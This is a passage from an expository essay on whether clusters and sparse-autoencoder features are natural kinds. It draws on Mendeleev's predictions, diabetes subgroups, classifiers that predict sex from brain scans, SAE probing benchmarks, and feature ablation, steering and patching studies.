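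More recent tests of convergence have had mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate one model's text embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both, which would hardly be possible unless the two shared some structure. But according to Lim and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that much of the apparent convergence disappears after calibration. Measures that compare whole representations no longer showed it clearly, though items still had similar close neighbours across models.

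Peng and colleagues compared individual features in their Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by checking whether they were active on the same texts, using about 89 million texts. They couldn't compare the features' directions because the two models have different activation spaces. Of the 131,072 features in each of the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The shared features included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetch plants. Peng and colleagues speculate that different models may share the same atoms and differ only in the directions that represent them. So far, the strong matches are about 8% of each dictionary, though the search may have missed some.

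### When agreement has another cause

Agreement between runs or models is weak evidence if they share something that would produce the agreement anyway, such as their initial values. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), the apparent stability gains of an SAE design called archetypal came from starting the runs with the same initial values. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in a widely used collection for Gemma 2 had been initialised with the same random seed, which probably helps explain why another team could match features across that model's layers. Ghosh and colleagues' runs may have the same problem. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different values.

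The order of the data matters too. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order in every run. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes features easier to match, so SAEs trained entirely independently could be less stable than these studies suggest.

Different companies' models also learn from much the same human writing. In 2025, Peng, Garg and two colleagues found that when two language models both answered a question in one test set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The models can't have learned a shared mistake from the facts, so they must have something else in common, such as their data or methods. Shared features could also come from shared data or methods. Peng and colleagues' dictionaries contain features for words that begin with "a" and for the Transformers films. Both might recur in any model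 trained on enough English, but the first reflects a writing system and the second a toy company's brand. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their atoms may describe only the text that people write.

Recurrence across different types of data would be more convincing. Peng and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, yet eight of the Gemini features for colours also responded to paintings in those colours. This is a little like getting Avogadro's number from both the colour of the sky and the motion of suspended grains. However, Gemini Embedding 2's developers designed it to place text and images in a single space. The researchers also picked the eight features by hand, and showed only the five paintings that activated each one most strongly. Comparing two models that had never shared any data would be a better test.

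A method can produce the same wrong answer every time. K-means set to find two groups will split a single bell curve near the middle in every large sample, so the split recurs with new seeds, new patients and new hospitals. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness, since they all favour descriptions that use few features. Finding the candidate again with a method that doesn't share this preference would be better evidence of a natural kind than finding it with a hundred more seeds of the same method.

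A failure to recur can also be misleading. A rare disease may be absent from the second hospital's records, and a rare feature may be missing from the next dictionary. Ramsay and Travers found no neon in their minerals, although air contains it.

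## Whether the candidate predicts properties not used to find it

A faulty method can find the same group in every dataset, but there is no reason to expect that group to predict properties the method did not use. Mendeleev's periodic table is the most famous classification to predict such properties correctly.

In 1869 Mendeleev arranged the sixty or so known elements by atomic weight, so that similar elements shared a column. Some places stayed empty, and he predicted that chemists would find elements to fill them. He called the missing element below silicon eka-silicon, and by 1871 he had worked out its properties in detail. *Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) explains that he interpolated from similar elements in the same column and from neighbours on either side. Silicon has an atomic weight of about 28, and tin, the next known element in the column, about 118. The average is 73,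 and Mendeleev predicted 72.

The German chemist Clemens Winkler discovered the element in 1886 and named it germanium. The University of Notre Dame sets Mendeleev's figures beside modern ones:

| Property | Predicted for eka-silicon | Measured for germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.61 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.32 |
| Specific heat (J/g·K) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Density of its oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.23 |
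| Density of its chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.844 |
| Boiling point of its chloride | below 100 °C | 84 °C |

Winkler's own figures were even closer. In *Germanium, Ge, a New Nonmetallic Element*, he reported a density of 5.469 for the element and 1.887 for the chloride.

Tables like this usually leave out failed predictions. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, point out that Mendeleev expected eka-silicon to be very hard to melt, but germanium melts at about 950 °C. He expected the melting point of gallium, another of his predicted elements, to fall between those of indium and aluminium, but it is 30 °C, below both.

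Many of the predicted elements don't exist. Lente (2019), in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*, lists 24 that Mendeleev proposed at one time or another, of which chemists have found ten. Mendeleev even gave an atomic weight of 0.17 to the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. Stewart is more forgiving, counting eight successes and setting aside the ether and another very light gas because Mendeleev's reasoning about them had little to do with the rest of the table. Five more failures were in the place of the lanthanides, a run of similar metals that the table had no room for, and Stewart counts these as one mistake. That seems reasonable, but the successes also came from a single table, so they aren't fully independent either.

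Mendeleev also used the table to overrule accepted measurements. Chemists gave beryllium an atomic weight of 14, and he changed it to 9.4. He doubled uranium's from 120 to 240. Both changes were right or nearly right. He also lowered tellurium's to put it before iodine, but that change was wrong.

### Prediction against fitting known facts

Philosophers disagree about whether Mendeleev's predictions were better evidence for the periodic table than its fit to the known elements. Whewell thought successful predictions carried extra weight, while Mill thought they were likely to impress only the "ignorant vulgar". Patrick Maher and Peter Lipton have used Mendeleev to support Whewell's side. By their account, chemists were lukewarm about the table when it merely accommodated the known elements. Then two of the predicted elements were discovered, and in 1882 the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev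 its Davy Medal.

Scerri and Worrall checked the citation for the medal. It praises the "marvellous regularity" of the known elements and mentions no new ones. The society also divided the award between Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had produced much the same table but predicted no new elements. So the medal is poor evidence that predictions won chemists over. Scerri and Worrall think that accommodating argon, which nobody had predicted, helped the table at least as much as any of the predictions did.

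The historian Stephen Brush has better evidence for the other side. In chemistry journals and textbooks of the period, he found that mentions of the periodic law rose sharply after the discovery of gallium in 1875. He concluded that many chemists gave the law more credit for a predicted element than for a known one, "but not thirty-one times as much", which is roughly the ratio needed for two predictions to outweigh sixty-two known elements. Scerri and Worrall accept that predictions attract attention, so the extra mentions could reflect excitement more than a change in how experts weighed the evidence. Still, at least one chemist treated the predictions as a test. In 1877 William Crookes awaited the discovery of eka-silicon "for the light which it must throw upon the theory in question".

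Scerri and Worrall's best argument doesn't depend on what chemists thought. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium, knew nothing of Mendeleev's prediction and might easily have found the metal in 1868. Gallium would then have been one more known element for the table to accommodate. It would be very odd if the same metal were weaker evidence just because someone had found it seven years earlier.

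They conclude that how much a fact supports a theory depends on whether anyone used the fact to build it. Astronomers had known for centuries before Ptolemy or Copernicus that planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards. Ptolemy had to set the speeds of his circles to reproduce these movements, so they barely support his theory. Copernicus did not have to adjust anything, because an observer on a moving Earth will see other planets appear to go backwards as the Earth overtakes them. The old observations therefore support his theory as much as new ones would have.

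Pulkkinen (2018) argues in *The Value of Completeness* that Mendeleev's case shouldn't count for either side of the dispute. Mendeleev used a row of oxide formulas in his table to guide his predictions, and he could not have made them without first fitting the known elements into the table.

By Scerri and Worrall's standard, survival records from 1990 can test a new patient subtype as well as next year's records can, as long as the 1990 records weren't used to find it. But an analyst can easily use survival data without giving it to the algorithm, for example by trying six different numbers of clusters and publishing the one whose groups differ most in survival. Mendeleev's failed predictions also suggest writing down all the predictions in advance. He drew up at least 65 versions of his table, and anyone who remembers only his three most famous predictions will think it was infallible.

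### What a label can add

Suppose X is a set of measurements, C is a group label that an algorithm computes from X, and Y is some new property, such as response to a drug. The mutual information I(C;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning C reduces uncertainty about Y. I(C;Y|X) is the same quantity for somebody who already knows X. It is always zero:

I(C;Y|X) = 0

Anyone who has the measurements can work out the label, so being told the label gives them nothing new. It also follows that

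I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C)

The last term is the information the measurements add about Y once the group is known. It can't be negative, so a label can't carry more information about Y than the measurements it came from.

Kinds can still be useful despite this, as gold shows. A jeweller might identify a ring as gold from its colour, density and resistance to acid. Once the jeweller knows that it is pure gold, those measurements add almost nothing to predictions of its melting point, its conductivity or how it will react with mercury. A good candidate should likewise keep nearly all the useful information in the measurements. For many different properties Y<sub>1</sub>, Y<sub>2</sub>, … Y<sub>n</sub>, I(C;Y<sub>j</sub>) should be close to I(X;Y<sub>j</sub>), even though the label takes very few bits (about 2.3 for five equally common groups). This should also hold in new hospitals, countries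 or laboratories.

The number of different properties a label predicts matters, because a label can predict one property well even when there are no real groups, as "tall" and "short" do with shoe size. If height follows a bell curve and shoe size rises in proportion to it, apart from random noise, splitting people into two groups at the average height captures 64% of the variation in shoe size that height could predict, and five well-placed groups capture 92%. Arbitrary groups do worse when the properties depend on several measurements. With five unrelated measurements that each follow a bell curve, no division into four groups can capture much more than a quarter of the predictable variation, averaged over all the ways a property might depend on them.

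The formula also assumes that whoever has X can make perfect use of it, which would take unlimited data. A doctor with thirty patients and a hundred measurements for each can't do that, so a good label might still improve the doctor's predictions by reducing how much there is to learn. Researchers have to test whether it does.

### Subgroups of adult diabetes

In 2018 Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues proposed dividing adult-onset diabetes into five diseases. According to the 2025 review *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, they used records of 8,980 patients from a Swedish registry. They put patients with antibodies typical of autoimmune diabetes in one group and used k-means clustering to divide the rest into four, based on age at diagnosis, body mass index, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) and estimates of how much insulin they made and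 how well they responded to it. The four groups were severe diabetes marked by a lack of insulin, severe diabetes marked by resistance to insulin, mild diabetes related to obesity, and mild diabetes related to age.

The groups differed in properties that k-means had not used. For instance, patients in the insulin-resistant group had a much higher risk of kidney disease. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggested that the groups might also help doctors choose treatments, but did not test this.

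Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, tested this with data from two drug trials. ADOPT had 4,351 newly diagnosed patients, and RECORD had 4,447 who had had diabetes for about seven years on average. They repeated the clustering on ADOPT and got groups with much the same profiles as the Swedish ones. But only 58% of patients were assigned to the same group with the new group centres as with the Swedish ones.

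The groups did predict how patients responded to drugs. Patients in the insulin-resistant group did best on rosiglitazone, and those in the age-related group did best on a sulfonylurea, an older type of diabetes tablet. The clustering had used neither fact. By the standard that Scerri and Worrall apply to Mendeleev, this is evidence in the groups' favour.

But plain measurements did as well or better:

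| What researchers wanted to predict | Subgroups | Simple measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in blood sugar over time, ADOPT (share of variation explained) | 8% | 9% (age at diagnosis alone) |
| The same, RECORD | 5% | 5% (age at diagnosis alone) |
| Response to three drugs, ADOPT (share of variation explained) | 15–20% | 32–35% (age, sex, body mass index and HbA1c) |
| Benefit from choosing the drug this way, RECORD (HbA1c, mmol/mol) | 1.8 | 3.9 (the same four) |

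The last row is the most useful for a doctor. The trials assigned drugs at random, so some patients happened to get a drug that would have been recommended for their subgroup and others did not. Dennis and colleagues compared the blood sugar of these two sets of patients, then did the same for recommendations based on simple measures.

The formula implies that a label can't predict better than a perfect use of the measurements behind it, so predicting worse than them is not in itself a failure. The label "gold" would also predict worse, but only very slightly. These groups predicted only about half as much about drug response as four simple measures did, even though the clustering had used those four and others. For the rise in blood sugar, all five groups together predicted no better than one of the measurements used to form them. One would expect these results from groups cut out of a continuum.

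Dennis and colleagues' result for kidney disease is weaker evidence against the groups than it seems. A measure of how fast the kidneys were filtering blood at the start of ADOPT explained 18% of the variation in time to kidney disease, while the groups explained 1%. After adjustment for that measure, the groups no longer clearly differed in risk. But kidney disease was defined as a filtering rate below 60, so a patient who started at 62 already nearly met the definition. Filtering rate was also not one of the measurements used for clustering. Only 80 patients in ADOPT developed the disease, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between groups. *Factors Associated with Risk of Diabetic Complications in Novel Cluster-Based Diabetes Subgroups*, a study of 1,520 Japanese patients, found that the insulin-resistant group still had a higher risk after adjustment for other risk factors.

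Later studies have often found the same groups. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review from 2023, counted 22 studies that replicated the four non-autoimmune groups and 12 that replicated links with complications or other outcomes. The 2025 review also treats the link between subgroups and complications as well supported. Neither kind of replication fully answers Dennis and colleagues. Age, weight and insulin resistance are related similarly in most populations, so k-means should keep dividing patients at similar places. Groups that differ in age and weight should also keep having different complications.

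The groups also vary more when researchers are less constrained in how they form them. *Clinical variable-based cluster analysis identifies novel subgroups with a distinct genetic signature* divides 687 Asian patients into three groups, the number that had the most support among 26 statistical indices. *Clinical characteristics and complication risks in data-driven clusters* reports four groups among 6,369 Chinese patients, including a mild form of insulin deficiency that is not one of the five Swedish groups. In a Ghanaian study, *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes*, all five Swedish groups reappeared, but 73% of the patients were in the obesity-related group, so the label did little to distinguish most patients from one another.

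Diabetes does include some clear kinds. Dennis and colleagues contrast the subgroups with forms of the disease caused by a change in a single gene. A genetic test identifies these forms reliably, and they have different best treatments. For example, patients with one such mutation can switch from insulin injections to sulfonylurea tablets. The mutation gives a doctor information that age and weight do not. By the end of 2025, there was plenty of evidence that Ahlqvist and colleagues' groups recur and predict complications, but much less that they are separate diseases.

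### Sorting brains by sex

With a trained classifier, by contrast, people supply the label and the algorithm learns to recover it from the measurements. Success at this does not prove that the label marks a kind. Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether there are male and female brains, and both sides have had evidence that looked strong.

The neuroscientist Daphna Joel and her colleagues examined scans of more than 1,400 people. They took the ten brain regions that differed most in size between men and women and classed each person's regions as male-typical, female-typical or intermediate (Medical Xpress, 2020). Most brains had a mix of these types, and Joel concluded that brains do not fall into two classes. Critics replied that algorithms can predict a person's sex from a brain scan with 80 to 90% accuracy.

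A little arithmetic shows that both findings can be true. Suppose that men and women differ by 0.4 standard deviations on each of 25 brain measurements, which are otherwise unrelated. The best possible accuracy from n such measurements that each differ by d is

accuracy = Φ(d√n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. One measurement gives 58%, hardly better than a coin toss, and all 25 give 84%. Yet fewer than one man in 200 would be on the male side of the midpoint for all of the first ten measurements. Sex would account for about 4% of the variation in any one measurement, and knowing one would reveal almost nothing about the next. The classifier would be accurate because it adds up many weak clues, and the brains would still be mosaics.

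Ward (2026) argues in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning* that the real dispute over male and female brains likewise comes mainly from conflicting assumptions about what a brain type would have to be, not from conflicting results. Ward thinks both sides assume something implausible. On cluster accounts of natural kinds, Joel's standard looks too strict, since a member of a kind need not have all of its typical properties, but accuracy is too lenient a standard. Ward argues that male and female brains are not natural kinds on a cluster account, and that supervised classification should not be confused with scientific classification.

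Khalidi notes in *Are Sexes Natural Kinds?* that Whewell called it artificial to classify plants by how many stamens and pistils their flowers have. People could do this almost perfectly by counting, but they could infer little else about a plant from the number of stamens. A botanist who learns that a plant is an angiosperm (a flowering plant) can infer a good deal about its seeds and pollen. A kind has to support inferences from the label to many other properties, and a classifier's accuracy only measures the inference from the properties to the label. Khalidi's paper is about whole animals, whose sex biologists define by the size of the egg or sperm cells they produce. The sexes could be natural kinds of animal even if there were no male and female kinds of brain, just as people with different blood types need not have different types of lung.

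A defender of two brain types could reply that individually weak clues might still add up to a real pattern. People can usually tell men's faces from women's, although no single measurement of a face is enough to distinguish them. This is a fair objection to anyone who looks at brain regions separately. It also fits the history in Lockhart's *Because the machine can discriminate*, in which neuroscientists turned to machine learning partly because they had stopped expecting each trait to have its own spot in the brain.

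This reply is testable. If the whole pattern marks a type of brain, the classifier's score should predict other traits, such as memory or the risk of depression, even among people of the same sex. Women whose brains it classifies as male should then resemble men in some of these traits. If they don't, the score is only an indirect measure of a person's sex, which is already known.

Accuracy also needs checking. Lockhart found 53 papers that predict sex from brain images. Twenty-six mainly aimed to show that brains come in two distinct forms, and another 16 demonstrated a new method, using sex as a convenient example. A classifier trained on two labels will sort every brain into one of two classes, so none of these studies could have discovered that there was only one type, or three. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, report that a widely publicised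 neural network misclassified 18% of people from outside its original sample, about average for the previous twelve years.

### Features against simple baselines

Like the diabetes subgroups, the features in an SAE's dictionary are computed from existing data, in this case a model's activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack. They could still help if they matched real concepts, because someone with few examples would then have to find only one or two relevant features instead of a pattern across thousands of activations.

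Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an address is in Manhattan. For each question, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a language model's activations. Some probes used the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between yes and no texts. The others applied five standard methods, such as logistic regression, to the raw activations. A score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect.

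To compare the methods fairly, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then tests it on new examples. Adding SAE probes to the options made the results slightly worse on average. The researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions. They then made the task harder in ways that ought to favour good concepts, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or giving some examples wrong labels. SAE probes did not improve average results in any of these conditions.

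The researchers also tried new settings, which matter more for judging whether a concept is a natural kind. One feature identified almost perfectly whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", scoring 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, it scored only 0.64 and did not respond to the French phrase at all. French speakers also have the concept of a living room, so this feature was closer to a detector for two English words.

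Another feature scored 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, though it mostly responded to full stops. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow had the same problem.

The features did have one success, which was to help reveal wrong labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and three language models, voting on a sample of the sentences, judged about a quarter of the labels wrong. On the mislabeled sentences, the single feature did much better than logistic regression on the raw activations, perhaps because the SAE had learned it without seeing any labels. But logistic regression could also uncover the wrong labels, and across the whole sample,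 with the labels corrected, the two were about equally accurate.

Whether SAE probes beat the baselines can depend on which baselines are used. An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAE features when each probe could use every word of the text, not only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the ordinary last-word baselines 19.6% of the time. That fell to 8.7% when the baselines also had a good way of using the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention that Jack Gallifant and colleagues beat the baselines on safety-related questions in 2025, but those baselines used only one word. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2026 finding that an SAE with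 random directions can match a trained one at probing also suggests that trained SAE features may give probes little advantage.

These results count against SAE features as a practical tool for probing more than against any particular feature. Each question was whether anything in a dictionary of up to a million features tracks one property, whereas a natural kind has to carry information about many properties at once. One feature identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989. That score doesn't show that Italy is a natural kind, but further tests could check whether the same feature also predicts the language on a sign, the currency in a story and the food on a menu, and whether it still does so in Japanese. Kantamneni and colleagues did not run such tests, and their comparison could not have replaced them.

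The "living room" feature may still be a model-level unit if the model uses it to handle that English phrase. Probes can't show whether it does, because they read the model's activity without changing it.

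## Whether intervening on the candidate has the expected effects

Scientists have often accepted that something exists because they could use it to change something else. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1997), in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, regards this as the best evidence that unobservable things exist. He came to this view after hearing about an experiment at Stanford, where physicists were looking for quarks with a third of an electron's charge. They gradually changed the electric charge on a small niobium ball and watched whether the charge passed from negative to positive at zero or at a third of a unit. A friend told Hacking that they raised the charge by spraying the ball with positrons and lowered it by spraying it with electrons, and he concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

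The physicists used electrons as tools to look for something still in doubt, rather than to find out whether electrons exist. The argument doesn't depend on every detail of the theory of electrons being right. In a 1983 passage that appears in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, Hacking suspected that no argument about how well theories represent the world could be final, and thought that anti-realism "has less of a grip" on interventions.

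Priestley could have argued the same way for phlogiston, which he thought he was adding to lead calx when he was really adding hydrogen. Successfully manipulating something is therefore better evidence that it exists than that we have described it correctly. Similarly, if a researcher amplifies a "salt" feature and the model starts writing about salt, the feature clearly affects the output, but its label could still be wrong.

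### Whether a kind needs a mechanism

Boyd required a mechanism behind a property cluster because he thought induction works only when categories fit the causal structure of the world. If properties merely happened to go together in the past, nobody would have a reason to expect them together in the next case. A mechanism provides that reason, and people who know the mechanism also know what they could change.

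Slater, who requires only stability, extends his example of the faulty thermostat by imagining a robot that switches it back on whenever it fails. But the robot might fail too, and so might a second robot that watches the first. He also describes a bird species in which short and long beaks are both more useful than medium ones. Natural selection is slowly splitting such a species, so it is hardly a mechanism that keeps the birds alike. Yet a conservation ecologist can infer a great deal about one bird from the others, because the change is too slow to matter.

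Part of the dispute is about what Boyd meant. de Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, points out that Boyd's 1989 definition was broader than the one philosophers usually discuss, because it also allowed clusters whose properties favour one another without a separate underlying mechanism. The broader definition still wouldn't satisfy Slater, who thinks some clusters last only because nothing has disturbed them.

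de Canson defends the narrower definition for diseases. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, which disrupts the signals between neurons. This explains why vision loss, lesions on MRI scans and growing disability tend to occur together, and why drugs that suppress the immune system help many patients. Craver's worry about when two mechanisms are the same does arise here, because doctors treat the relapsing and progressive forms as one disease for some purposes and as two for others. de Canson accepts this, but replies that no change of purpose could turn multiple sclerosis and heart disease into a single disease, because no one mechanism produces both and nothing else.

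Onishi and Serpico reply to Slater more generally that an account without causes is "too slender" to explain some of the inferences scientists make. Slater seems right that people can make predictions from a stable cluster without knowing what holds it together, but they can't tell what will happen if they interfere with it. For example, a falling barometer reliably signals a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring one, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A hospital could use a subtype that meets Slater's standard to forecast which patients will need dialysis, but to treat the subtype, it would have to know which of the subtype's properties cause the others.

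### Ablating and amplifying a feature

Researchers can interfere with a neural network far more precisely than with a patient. To test an SAE feature, they usually do something like this:

1. Run the model on a text and record the activation h at the SAE's layer.
2. Use the SAE to work out z, the list of feature strengths for that activation.
3. Copy z to a new list, z′, and change the entry for one feature. Setting it to zero ablates the feature, and raising it amplifies (or "steers" with) the feature.
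4. Replace h with the edited activation h′.
5. Let the rest of the model run, and compare its output with the output of the unedited run.

The edit in step 4 is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where D is a table with one column for each feature's decoder direction. Since z′ and z differ in a single entry, the formula adds a multiple of a single direction. If the feature's strength is 3, ablating it subtracts three times its direction from h, and doubling it adds three times its direction. Everything else in h stays as it was.

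It might seem simpler to give the model the SAE's reconstruction with one feature missing. The trouble is that the reconstruction is never perfect. If h = Dz + b + e, where b is a constant that the SAE adds and e is its error, then the edited reconstruction is

Dz′ + b = h + D(z′ − z) − e

This removes the error along with the feature, so a change in the output could come from removing either. The error can easily be the larger of the two. Suppose an SAE uses 32 features at a time and explains 81.6% of the variation in the activations. If the 32 contribute equally and don't overlap, each accounts for about 2.6% of the variation, while the error accounts for 18.4%, or about seven times as much. A researcher can partly correct for this by using the full reconstruction in the comparison run, so that both runs lack the error, but both runs then use a slightly damaged model.

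### The right effect by the wrong route

A related technique, patching, copies part of an activation from one run into another. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save part of an activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the inserted part seems to carry the landmark's location.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can have the expected effect even if the model never uses that direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its input unchanged. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is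 always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

Suppose the network's input is 3, and a researcher patches in activity from a run with an input of 5:

| What the researcher copies | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The third unit | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The second unit | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The diagonal direction between the first and second units | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |

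The last patch works as well as copying the third unit. The two runs differ along the diagonal because the first unit differs between them. Copying that difference also moves the second unit, which is otherwise always zero, so the patch works through a path that the network doesn't otherwise use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands milk to somebody, the model supplies "Mary". Earlier work had traced how it does this. Makelov's team used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that would switch the answer. They searched in a layer that lies between the parts known to produce the answer but seemed to contribute almost nothing itself. Patching along the direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average.

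They then ran two controls. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later parts of the model, the effect fell to 13.5%, although it should not have changed. When they patched the whole layer, the model's preference for the correct name rose by 8%. If the layer really carried the information, patching all of it should have had a larger effect than patching one direction. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the method failed this null control.

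The same controls supported a different direction, in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). Patching it changed the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. The effect was 127.5% without the disconnected part, whose definition is only approximate here, and 123.6% for the whole stream. Later layers have to read from this total, so a patch has less opportunity to create a new route around it.

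Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can also count as illusions by this definition, and attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the three-unit network because, as Makelov and colleagues note, its hidden layer could be described with rotated axes, and the diagonal would then serve as the working unit. It seems less persuasive for the GPT-2 result, where such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components.

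More recent work suggests that the problem is general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested how often interventions rely on such pathways by planting some in pretrained language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. When DAS had trained with a certain type of pathway present, 81–100% of its successful patches on a task about gender worked mainly through planted pathways.

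The same researchers also propose a control that holds later units at the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output and measures how much of the effect disappears. This test could distinguish an intervention that succeeded by the wrong route from one that succeeded by the right route 82–100% of the time, as long as the pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range.

SAE features should be less prone to this than DAS directions, because nobody chose them for their effect on the output. But steering often sets a feature well above its natural strength, which puts the model in states it never reaches by itself. Effects within the feature's ordinary range are therefore better evidence. Ablation can also miss a real unit if another component takes over when that unit stops working. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that some models have normally idle backup components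 that do this.

### Features that match a concept but never activate

Ablating a feature can have an effect only if the feature is active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested how often a feature points in the right direction but never activates. Bal gave a small network 32 artificial concepts to store in eight dimensions. The network stored 22 well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the network's activity, found the feature closest to each of the 22 concepts, and ablated it.

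In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never activated when their concept was present. Bal's abstract describes these as 77% of the features that pass the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, but only one of the 17 passed it, with a similarity of 0.92. A second run is more informative because it counted only features above the threshold. Three of 18 were inactive in the poor SAE, and two of 22 in the good one. These cases are much rarer but more surprising, because all five features had similarities between 0.986 and 0.9998.

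All five had the same cause. When two concepts rarely occur together, a network can save space by storing them in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one feature for the line, and because SAE features can't have negative strengths, that feature was active for the first concept but never for the second. The matching procedure ignored the sign, so it paired both concepts with the same feature.

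Ablating the feature had no effect on the second concept, but steering with it did. When Bal steered one such feature in reverse, the output for the second concept rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. A feature's direction can therefore control the output for a concept that never activates the feature. By Freiesleben's standard, such a feature doesn't represent the second concept, because it would also have to be active when the concept is present, which steering alone can't establish.

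These results come from a toy network and very few cases. Bal also checked 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2, using a much lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven had a match, and one of the seven matching features never activated. A single feature was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Checking whether a feature activates takes almost no computing time, so there is little reason to match features by direction alone.

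### Intervening on a model of cells and on the cells themselves

In biology, researchers can compare interventions on a model with interventions in the world. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two networks each trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. These models process a cell's genes much as a language model processes words. For each feature, Kendiukhov checked whether the 20 genes that activated it most strongly included unusually many from any known group, such as the genes for cell division. About 52% of Geneformer's 82,525 features matched at least one group, as did 31% of scGPT's 24,527.

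Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-labelled Geneformer features, each in 200 cells, and compared how much the model's predictions changed for the genes in the matching group and for all the others:

specificity = |average change for matching genes| / |average change for other genes|

The median score was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. The highest score was 114.5, for a feature linked to cell differentiation. In scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature reached 2. That comparison is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov had not saved the genes' real activity levels for scGPT and had to give every gene the same value.

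The Geneformer result has weaknesses too. Kendiukhov replaced each activation with the edited reconstruction instead of using the formula for h′. The SAE explained 81.6% of the variation in that layer and used 32 features at a time, so each ablation may have removed much more than one feature. The measure can also mislead, because increases and decreases cancel out in an average, and they cancel more completely over thousands of genes than over a few dozen. If an ablation moved every prediction up or down at random, comparing 20 matching genes with 2,000 others would typically give a ratio of about 10. One feature scored 114.5 partly because its average effect on other genes was almost zero.

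A null control with random groups of genes, each as large as the real one, would show how much of the 2.36 arises in this way. There is some reason to think the effect isn't all noise. For nine of the ten most specific features, ablation lowered the predictions for the matching genes. This is what one would expect if the model was using the feature to predict them, and random changes would rarely be so consistent.

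The other test used data from a line of human leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had silenced genes one at a time. Kendiukhov chose 100 of these genes, 48 of which produce transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down). For each one, Kendiukhov ran 20 of the altered cells through Geneformer, noted which features changed, and checked whether those features' top genes included the factor's known targets more often than expected by chance.

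Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. But the responding features matched the factor's known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors, or 6%, when Kendiukhov had set 30% as the standard for success. Because the SAE had been trained only on leukaemia cells, Kendiukhov trained another that also covered immune, kidney and lung cells. This time five factors passed, none of them among the original three. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass two or three of 48 by chance, so even the few successes may not be real.

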